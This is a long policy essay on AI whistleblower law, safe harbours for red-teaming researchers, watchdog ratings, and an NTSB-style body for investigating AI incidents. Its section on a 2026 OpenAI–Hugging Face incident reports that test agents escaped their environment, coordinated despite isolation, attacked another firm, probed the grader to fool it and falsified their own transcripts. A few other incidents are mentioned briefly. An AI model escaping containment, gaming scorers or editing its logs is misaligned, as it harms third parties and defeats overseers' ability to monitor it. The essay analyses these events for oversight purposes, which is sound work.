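In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up agreements that bar criticism of the company over risks, and to create an anonymous way for employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after those routes had failed. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them much, because those laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them involved legal conduct.

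OpenAI had already dismissed a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, that April over an alleged leak. By his account, which *OpenAI #8* covers in detail, he had shared a safety planning document with three outside researchers after checking it for sensitive information. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised internally did not lead to his departure.

### The dismissals of October 2026

A similar dispute began on 1 October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. The company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third,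 Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports differing accounts from the three former employees. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She said she had received access to the account for recruiting and that the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' behaviour easy to monitor. In a joint letter, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to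 the press.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the details or link the dismissals to METR.

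Outsiders can't tell who is right. Employers often have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, and Wang's account suggests that at least one accusation had nothing to do with METR. But if OpenAI did dismiss Korbak over his contact with METR, it should be able to state which rule he broke without revealing secrets. Employees who deal with evaluators need to know what contact is allowed. Without a clear rule, a cautious engineer will send every question from METR to the legal department, and METR will learn less.

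The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. OpenAI did sign a new, limited agreement with METR in November. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 31 October that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company.

Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals exposed the risks of self-policing. The disputed facts don't fully support his argument, but the case shows how little an employer has to explain. In most of the United States, including California, a company can dismiss an employee without giving a reason unless a law or contract forbids it.

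### What three whistleblower laws cover

The law protects an employee only if it covers that person, the kind of problem they report and the recipient they tell. The table compares California's SB 53, the EU's whistleblower directive as it applies to the AI Act, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill.

| | SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | In the Senate since May 2025, and also proposed as an amendment to the defence bill in June 2026 |
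| Who is covered | Employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, trainees, former staff, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees, plus contractors under the amendment |
| What they may report | A substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger even if it is legal |
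| Whom they may tell | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate | The company's reporting channel or a public authority, and in some cases the public | Federal officials, Congress, managers and others at the company who can investigate |
| Remedy | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees | Interim relief and compensation | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |

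SB 53 covers the fewest people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. SB 53 doesn't clearly protect an engineer who trains models, even though that engineer may see a danger before the safety team does. California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap, because it protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government.

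Sayidali and colleagues also object to SB 53's high threshold for danger, which requires a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53, an OpenAI employee who had foreseen that an agent might escape from a test and enter another company's servers would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger came from a risk on that scale. The federal bill would require only a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. The difference matters less when a developer has also broken SB 53, for instance by ignoring its published safety framework, because SB 53 also protects employees who report violations.

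SB 53 helps employees who cannot easily prove why they were dismissed. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. Employees rarely have documents that would settle such a dispute. Under SB 53, a covered employee must show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. The EU directive also requires the employer to justify its decision.

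The EU whistleblower directive protects many more people, and the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk are broad enough that workers can report many dangers as breaches. They can go straight to a public authority. The directive also protects workers who go public if authorities fail to act in time, usually three months, or if the danger is imminent. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool that accepts anonymous reports. But the directive works through national laws in Europe, and most frontier developers employ most of their researchers in America. An engineer in San Francisco could report to the AI Office but, if fired for it, probably couldn't rely on a European court to get the job back.

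The federal bill would help more of these people. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it, and he and the Democrat Chris Coons later put nearly identical protections into the amendment to the defence bill. Grassley's bill would also stop companies from using agreements signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration. Its remedies include reinstatement and back pay, according to Grassley's announcement on Capitol Releases. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and Encode AI, backed the bill in a letter quoted by Capitol Releases. The bill was still a proposal in August 2026. The amendment has a better chance than most bills on AI because Congress usually passes the defence bill in December.

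Employees of listed companies have some federal protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers those who report suspected fraud against shareholders, so an Anthropic employee who thinks the company has misled investors about its safety record may have stronger rights since the listing. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a large case. None of the laws in the table offers a reward, though rewards seem to encourage reporting. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money recovered for the government, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards may also encourage weak claims, and they would be hard to calculate for a danger that never caused a loss.

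### Does telling an evaluator count?

An employee who reports a problem to METR, an outside evaluator, would probably not be protected under any of the three measures. SB 53 lists the people an employee may tell, and outside evaluators aren't among them. The EU directive normally protects reports made to an authority or through the company's own channel. The federal bill covers reports to some people who work for the employer, if the employee reasonably believes they can investigate the problem. A lawyer could argue that this includes an evaluator embedded at the company, but courts haven't tested the argument.

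An employee who wants legal protection is safer reporting to California's attorney general than to METR, although METR is much more likely to understand a problem with a training run. This is odd now that the White House accord relies on outside auditors. Legislators could fix it by also protecting employees who report to accredited auditors. Companies would reasonably object if the law let staff give trade secrets to any group that called itself an evaluator, so it could protect only disclosures that are relevant to the audit and made to auditors the company has hired or a regulator has approved.

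The directive also lets European companies appoint an outside body to run their internal reporting channels, and a report to that body counts as a report to the company. An AI developer could appoint an evaluator to do this. Elsewhere, a company could promise in the evaluation contract not to discipline anyone for answering the evaluator's questions in good faith. It would be sensible to let employees enforce that promise themselves, since the evaluator may not want to sue a company it relies on for access.

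### Researchers who test without permission

The company can't fire outside researchers, but they usually need an account with it to test its models. To find out whether a model will help someone make a weapon, a tester may have to get around its safeguards, which the terms of service generally forbid. The company's monitoring system may then close the account, because a tester's queries can look exactly like an attacker's.

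Around the start of 2024, the film concept artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus tested the image generator Midjourney and showed that it could produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney suspended Southen during the work, and he had to open more accounts to finish it.

Researchers may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, under which prosecutors can bring charges and companies can sue. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), so merely misusing information that one is allowed to see is generally not a crime under it. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it isn't clear whether "security research" includes testing a chatbot for racial bias or dangerous medical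 advice.

Copyright law also creates some uncertainty, because it restricts breaking digital locks on protected works. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption for AI testing. The office refused in October 2024, largely because the obstacles they described came from companies' terms and account bans rather than from that restriction. Prosecutors seem unlikely to charge an honest tester under any of these laws. The more realistic threat is that a company closes a tester's account in the middle of a project, or that a university lawyer advises against starting one.

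### The proposal for a safe harbour

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and others asked AI companies to protect good-faith researchers who follow company rules on reporting faults. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue these researchers for their work. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend their accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

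In response to an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper, OpenAI extended its existing promise to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though they still found the scope somewhat unclear. They compared developers' policies in 2024 and found that companies' promises mostly covered ordinary security flaws, such as a fault that exposes customers' data. Many reward schemes for reporting flaws excluded other kinds of problems, such as a researcher getting a model to give bomb-making instructions.

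Several of the same researchers went further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which called for a standard form for reporting faults in AI systems and a central body to pass each report to every developer affected, since a trick that works on one model often works on others. In January 2026 HackerOne, a firm that runs reporting schemes for many companies, published a standard safe-harbour promise for AI research. It protects a researcher only where a company has adopted it.

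Safe harbours could protect attackers, because anyone caught extracting instructions for a cyberattack could claim to be doing research, and the company might hesitate to close the account. This is a serious objection to a promise never to suspend researchers, since the company has to decide within minutes and often doesn't know who is behind an account. It is a weaker objection to a promise not to sue, because the company can wait to see whether the person reported the fault promptly and kept it private until the company could repair it, or sold it.

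Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent organisations, such as universities, could vet researchers before they receive protected accounts, since a company that did the vetting could favour friendly researchers. They also propose a fair appeals process for suspended accounts. Brundage and colleagues support targeted safe harbours only for those who follow established best practices. They want to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody would have to pay for harm caused by an auditor's careless work.

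These conditions would probably keep out most attackers, but strict vetting also excludes people with no institution behind them, such as Southen, an artist with a subscription. A company could handle this by offering the legal promise to everyone who follows its rules and reserving protected accounts for people an independent body has vetted.

### Rating companies from public documents

Campaign and rating groups need even less access than these researchers. They can compare a company's safety policy with what it later publishes about a model, keep copies of web pages that the company edits, and read court papers and company filings.

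For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies on evidence its staff collect, including answers to a questionnaire. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. Journalists and legislators can easily use such grades, but a company that publishes a lot can outscore one with better practices that it keeps private.

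The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, avoids part of this problem by scoring only whether a developer has published particular facts about its data, computing power, model and users. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, partly because developers gave the researchers information they had not published before. The average fell back to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers had changed some of the questions and companies, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement didn't last across the industry.

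Close reading of public documents alone can also uncover a possible breach of the law that is specific enough to check. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a small nonprofit, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune reported. OpenAI had classed the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own published framework then required safeguards to stop the model from acting on its own against its developers' wishes, and that the release documents showed OpenAI hadn't applied them. OpenAI answered that the framework was ambiguous, that it required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, and that the company had complied with the law. Only a court or the attorney general could settle the dispute.

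Campaigners' best-documented success concerns OpenAI's restructuring. In late 2024 the company planned to end its nonprofit's control over the business. California nonprofits petitioned the state's attorney general, and in April 2025 former employees and outside experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported. In May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, a decision it said it made after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Elon Musk was also suing to stop the plan, so the campaigners can't take all the credit, and they didn't get everything they wanted. They probably succeeded because two officials had legal authority over the nonprofit and were willing to use it.

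Other campaigns are harder to assess. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to the Senate to demand binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They relied on that summer's public incidents and whistleblower accounts. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), by early December Congress had three serious proposals for a new federal regulator that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. The incidents would have pushed legislators in that direction even without the letter, so it is impossible to isolate the letter's effect.

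### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025, during OpenAI's dispute with Musk, OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents, to at least seven nonprofits, including some that had opposed the company's restructuring. The nonprofits included Encode, the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner to serve him a subpoena from OpenAI. The company asked for his private messages about SB 53, a bill that Encode had helped to promote and that was then before the legislature. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that OpenAI wanted to know whom his group had talked to about the company's restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

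Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas, pointing out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether Musk was behind them. Encode and the Midas Project denied any connection with Musk. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", even though he thought saying so might put his career at risk.

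OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk was secretly paying for criticism, since he runs a competing AI company and had given money to the Future of Life Institute years earlier. The court and the public also had reason to know. But a request about payments from Musk would have covered that. Messages about a state bill had little to do with whether he was financing the lawsuit's supporters, and handing over contacts with journalists could have frightened off sources. Whatever OpenAI intended, the breadth of the requests gave other small groups a reason to hesitate before criticising it.

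### Lawsuits, legal costs and donors

Many American states have laws against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which are brought mainly to silence critics. In California, a critic sued by a company can ask the court to dismiss such a case early. If the case concerns speech on a public issue, the company must show that it has a reasonable chance of winning. Demands for documents usually stop while the court decides, and a critic who wins can recover legal fees.

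The California law helped the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on X. X sued it in 2023, claiming that the group had broken the site's terms by collecting posts automatically and that X had lost tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed.

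Protection under anti-SLAPP laws depends heavily on where a company sues. X sued Media Matters, another critic, in a federal court in Texas, where federal courts don't apply the state's anti-SLAPP law, and there is no federal equivalent. The New York Times reported that by mid-2025 Media Matters had run up about $15 million in legal fees from that dispute and related cases and investigations. The group had also laid off staff. A rating group with a handful of employees couldn't survive a fraction of that expense, even with a winning case. EU countries had until May 2026 to adopt a directive with similar safeguards, but it covers only civil cases with a cross-border element.

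Anti-SLAPP laws do little about subpoenas like OpenAI's, because the groups that received them weren't being sued. A group can ask the court to cancel or narrow a subpoena, but it has to pay a lawyer to do so. American courts give some protection to groups' supporters and private discussions. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the civil rights organisation's membership list because members could face reprisals. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), a federal appeals court used similar reasoning to protect a political campaign's internal messages from its opponents in a lawsuit.

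Donor privacy is awkward for groups that demand openness from AI companies. A reader who sees a harsh rating should be able to find out whether a competitor paid for it. Groups could address most of this concern by publishing their large donors and any money from AI companies or their owners, as METR largely does. Small donors could stay anonymous, because a $50 donation is too small to buy a rating. If a company suspects that a rival secretly paid for a rating, a judge can let it ask about payments from that rival without giving it the group's full donor list.

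## How a finding changes what a company does

A watchdog that can publish safely still needs somebody to act on its findings. Managers often fix a fault themselves, especially if the repair is cheap. If they refuse, the watchdog has to reach people with power over them, and different people will need different things from the watchdog.

| Who can act | What the watchdog must supply | Where the route breaks |
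| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's board | A specific decision for directors to take, while they can still take it | Directors see only the managers' summary, or want the launch as much as the managers do |
| A regulator | Evidence that the company broke a particular legal duty | No such duty exists, or the regulator lacks staff or political support |
| Customers and public buyers | A plain verdict that lets them compare products | The danger falls on other people, or every supplier has the same fault |
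| Insurers and investors | An estimate of how likely a loss is and how large it could be | The policy caps the loss, or the risky project also promises high profits |
| Courts | Proof that survives cross-examination, about harm to someone entitled to sue | The case takes years, or ends in a confidential settlement |
| The public and legislators | An account that a non-specialist can follow | Attention moves on before anyone changes a law |

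The board can act fastest, because directors can stop a launch on the day they read the report. But they have to know what the watchdog wants them to decide. If the watchdog tells them only that a model's safeguards "have weaknesses", they can discuss the matter and move on. If it recommends holding the model back until a second team has tried and failed to break the safeguards, they have to accept or refuse, and the minutes will record their decision.

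Customers respond most to faults that hurt them. A hospital will care whether a model gives wrong doses, but it has less reason to care whether the developer's unreleased models are breaking into other companies. Governments are large enough buyers to demand precautions that protect everyone. To help them do so, a watchdog has to give officials something they can copy into a contract, such as a named test and a pass mark. A department that already depends on the product may still find it too expensive to stop using it.

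Publicity can change behaviour without a new law. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) studied the US workplace safety agency, which began issuing press releases in 2009 about fines above roughly $40,000. After a release, nearby workplaces in the same industry had 73% fewer violations, and Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement. Those employers knew that an inspector could fine them too, so publicity worked alongside legal powers. Publicity would probably have less effect on a frontier AI company, which is in the news every day and in most of the United States faces no inspector.

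### An investigator that can't give orders

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and serious accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and ships. It can't fine an airline, ground an aircraft or write a rule, but aviation companies and regulators take its findings seriously.

One reason is its separation from the regulator. Congress set the board up inside the Department of Transportation in 1967, then made it fully independent in 1974. An investigator may have to conclude that a crash happened partly because the Federal Aviation Administration approved a bad design, which is difficult if the investigator and the agency answer to the same minister.

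The board also has a legal right to evidence. Its investigators can enter an accident site, inspect records, test wreckage and demand documents and testimony, and a court can enforce those demands. Manufacturers and airlines supply engineers who help establish the facts, but the board keeps out their lawyers and insurers and writes its own analysis. Congress has barred people from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though they can use the factual material investigators gather.

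Someone must also be required to answer a watchdog's recommendations. When the US National Transportation Safety Board addresses a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to reply in writing. The reply, which is public, must state whether the department will carry out the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give a timetable or reasons for refusing. The board also makes recommendations to companies and state governments, but the law that sets this deadline doesn't oblige them to reply.

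The NTSB has long reported an acceptance rate of a little over 80% for its recommendations. When it closes a recommendation, it counts the response as acceptable if the recipient did what the board asked, did more, or did something else that the board considers good enough. The rate therefore depends on the board's own judgment. An easy change to a manual also counts the same as an expensive redesign, and the rate does not measure delay. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the board urged the railway regulator to look into automatic systems that could stop a train. Congress required such systems only in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020.

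### What an AI accident investigator would need

Common Dreams quotes two advocates, Arnold and Llerena, who want a federal body modeled on the NTSB to investigate serious AI incidents. Like the NTSB, it could compel documents and testimony, and it could bring in outside experts such as METR. But an AI body would also need some things that already exist in aviation.

A watchdog would first have to learn that something had happened. Unlike a plane crash, which is hard to hide, an AI agent's intrusion into another organisation's system can go unnoticed by the agent's developer. In October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that defines terms investigators can use for such events. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that a "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and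 compromises the limits its operator set, whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A "near-miss" creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. The guidance also asks developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

Someone would have to answer a watchdog's recommendations. The NTSB can send its recommendations to a regulator that can change the rules, but no US federal agency has that power over frontier AI. Congress could instead require AI companies to reply publicly. A 90-day deadline for replies would be too long for some recommendations, since a company may have replaced the model by then.

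Companies would also have to be candid. Hoefer points out that a frank account of what engineers knew, and when, helps prevent the next incident but could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Aviation has eased this conflict for close calls. Since 1976, NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and others. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. An AI law could protect prompt reports in the same way while leaving companies liable for the damage they cause.

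Funding an AI investigator like the NTSB would be less of a problem than protecting it from political interference. The NTSB has roughly 400 staff and a yearly budget of about $140 million, which is small compared with what a frontier AI company spends. But President Trump dismissed one of the board's members, Alvin Brown, in 2025, and after *Slaughter* the leaders of an AI investigator might be no better protected from dismissal.

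### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident that prompted these proposals began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, dates the agents' first attempts to escape the test environment to around 9 July and the attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July.

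On 28 July METR published a proposal for outside investigations of such events. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wanted companies to track incidents systematically and to investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. These researchers should be able to run the models involved and analyse training data.

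The next evening, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research arrived at OpenAI. According to METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. The visit was supposed to last two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice to deal with questions and gaps in the data, and they spent six days on site in total. METR published the report on 26 August.

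The report came out just over six weeks after the attack ended, while the NTSB usually needs a year or more for a final report on a major crash. Nobody can read over a thousand very long transcripts in a few weeks, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them went on to join the attack. Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas IAPS had described the attack as a search for the test's answers.

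The remedy depends on why the agents misbehaved. If they had only wanted the answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on hiding the answers better. METR's account also gives OpenAI a reason to remove impossible tasks and watch for agents working together. The agents had researched how to falsify their own records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A company can't rely on transcripts to catch misbehaviour if the model can edit them. In October, METR argued that companies should protect their tools for observing AI agents as critical security infrastructure.

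The investigation was severely limited. OpenAI set the dates it covered. The agreed scope was seven questions, which left out earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation and its planned repairs. METR could therefore explain what the agents did, but not why OpenAI took days to notice or whether its repairs were adequate. An NTSB investigator would have pursued both questions. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning verbatim, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version.

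METR also admitted that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." An investigator with a legal right to return wouldn't have to worry about losing access.

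OpenAI still deserves credit for voluntarily inviting outsiders into an ongoing investigation and giving them more data when they complained of gaps.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR's. METR had not seen it and did not check its claims. OpenAI promised to secure its research network, monitor its agents' reasoning more closely, do more to align its models during training, and centralize incident response. It also argued that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI could have detected the incident by applying those safeguards to its own tests.

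METR's work informed OpenAI's report, but OpenAI would have tightened its security anyway because its agents had just attacked another firm. Its later agreements with outside assessors show that it became more open, but not which part of the affair persuaded it.

Legislators had begun to act before METR finished. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, six House members from both parties proposed compulsory security audits by accredited auditors, and a separate bill would have let federal authorities halt a model, according to a Reuters story on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Public Citizen asked for an investigation and binding safeguards in an open letter of 31 July, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). Neither bill had become law by early December.

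METR's findings gave legislators better facts to argue about. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, stressed that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, introduction to *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that he told senators the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, and that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious project. Senator Andy Kim worried that many similar incidents never become public.

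The committee had invited Sam Altman to the same hearing, and he declined. The Senate committee could have subpoenaed him, which METR cannot do, but it didn't.

The courts may be even slower. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It sought an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but no damages. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that criminal laws often require proof of what a person intended, which makes them difficult to apply when no person intended the attack. He suggested strict liability, under which a company would be liable if its agents injured people or damaged critical infrastructure, whether or not it had been careless. Roll Call's *Senators debate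 liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, was preparing a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their agents.

Strict liability would make a watchdog's job easier in one respect, because a victim would need to show only that the company's agents did the damage. METR's report covers that in detail but includes much less about whether OpenAI had been careless.

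### Anthropic's threshold

METR's reviews of Anthropic depend on a different kind of response, in which the company changes its own assessment because METR has found fault with it.

The clearest example came in the spring of 2026, after METR criticised the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took account of changes that Anthropic was expected to make, and an appendix explained how METR's two reviews differed, so readers could see that the company had responded. But the response was a better document, and a company can improve its written reasoning without changing what it does.

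One of METR's objections in the spring was that the February argument overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work itself. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered newer models and listed an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the company's safety policy. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the report's publication date as 14 August and the end of the period it covered as 15 July. Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but did not think the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

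On 5 November, METR judged that the report had understated the speed-up and that the July models could already have crossed the early warning threshold. But it agreed that the risk from those models was low.

Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The reason it gave was "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not what it had observed from current models.

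The dates don't prove that METR forced the announcement. METR's doubt was about models that existed in July, while Anthropic's reason was about future models, so the company did not concede METR's point. Both could be right, because the threshold applies whether a company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. A company selling shares also has to consider what investors need to know. Both organisations had studied much of the same internal data, so they could have reached similar conclusions separately.

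METR may still have had some influence, perhaps before it published anything, because its staff had been discussing the evidence with Anthropic's for weeks. An embedded evaluator could ask for dated internal records of when someone at Anthropic first proposed declaring the threshold met, which would help show whether METR influenced the decision.

The declaration is also only an intermediate step. Outsiders should next find out which precautions Anthropic added or what work it postponed because it had met the threshold. A company that writes its own thresholds can revise them as its models approach them, sometimes for good reasons. The public therefore needs a watchdog that keeps the old versions and checks each model against the version in force at the time.

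### When success means that nothing happens

A watchdog that prevents an accident has no visible result to point to. If no AI causes a catastrophe next year, METR, the regulators and the companies could all claim some credit, but the reason could also be luck.

Accident counts can mislead even when accidents are common. Los Angeles County began grading restaurants on hygiene in 1998 and made them display the grade. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) estimated that this cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by about 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found a similar fall in other parts of Southern California, where grading had not changed. A huge salmonella outbreak had struck the region just before the policy began, so illness would have fallen anyway.

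Random selection avoids this problem. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared Californian workplaces that inspectors had picked at random with similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards. There are too few frontier companies for a trial like that, but each has many internal systems. A watchdog could choose at random which monitoring systems to attack this spring and which to leave until autumn, then compare how many weaknesses it found in each group. Even this would be expensive, at three weeks of expert work per system, and staff might apply what they learned from the first group to the second.

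A watchdog can more easily measure the steps between a danger and a response, such as how long a company takes to notice an incident. OpenAI took about nine days to notice the escape. Anthropic took roughly two months in a case Hoefer reports, in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July and the company noticed only in late September. A watchdog can also record how long each repair took and whether the fault was still there on retesting.

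The number of reported near-misses is hard to interpret because a rise can mean that the models are more dangerous, that the company is looking more carefully, or that employees have stopped hiding problems. A sudden fall to zero should probably worry a watchdog more than a steady rise. To find out which explanation is right, the watchdog could plant harmless faults in a system and see how many the company's monitors catch.

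An acceptance rate like the NTSB's would be useful for AI, provided the watchdog published every recommendation and how difficult each one was. Otherwise it could reach 100% by recommending only what companies already planned to do. To check for this, a company could deposit a sealed copy of its plans, including the release date and safeguards, with the watchdog before a review starts. If the company later delayed the model or added a safeguard, readers could see that its plans had changed during the review. A company might pad the plan with bad ideas so that it could look responsive by dropping them, but it would have to explain to its board why it had included them.
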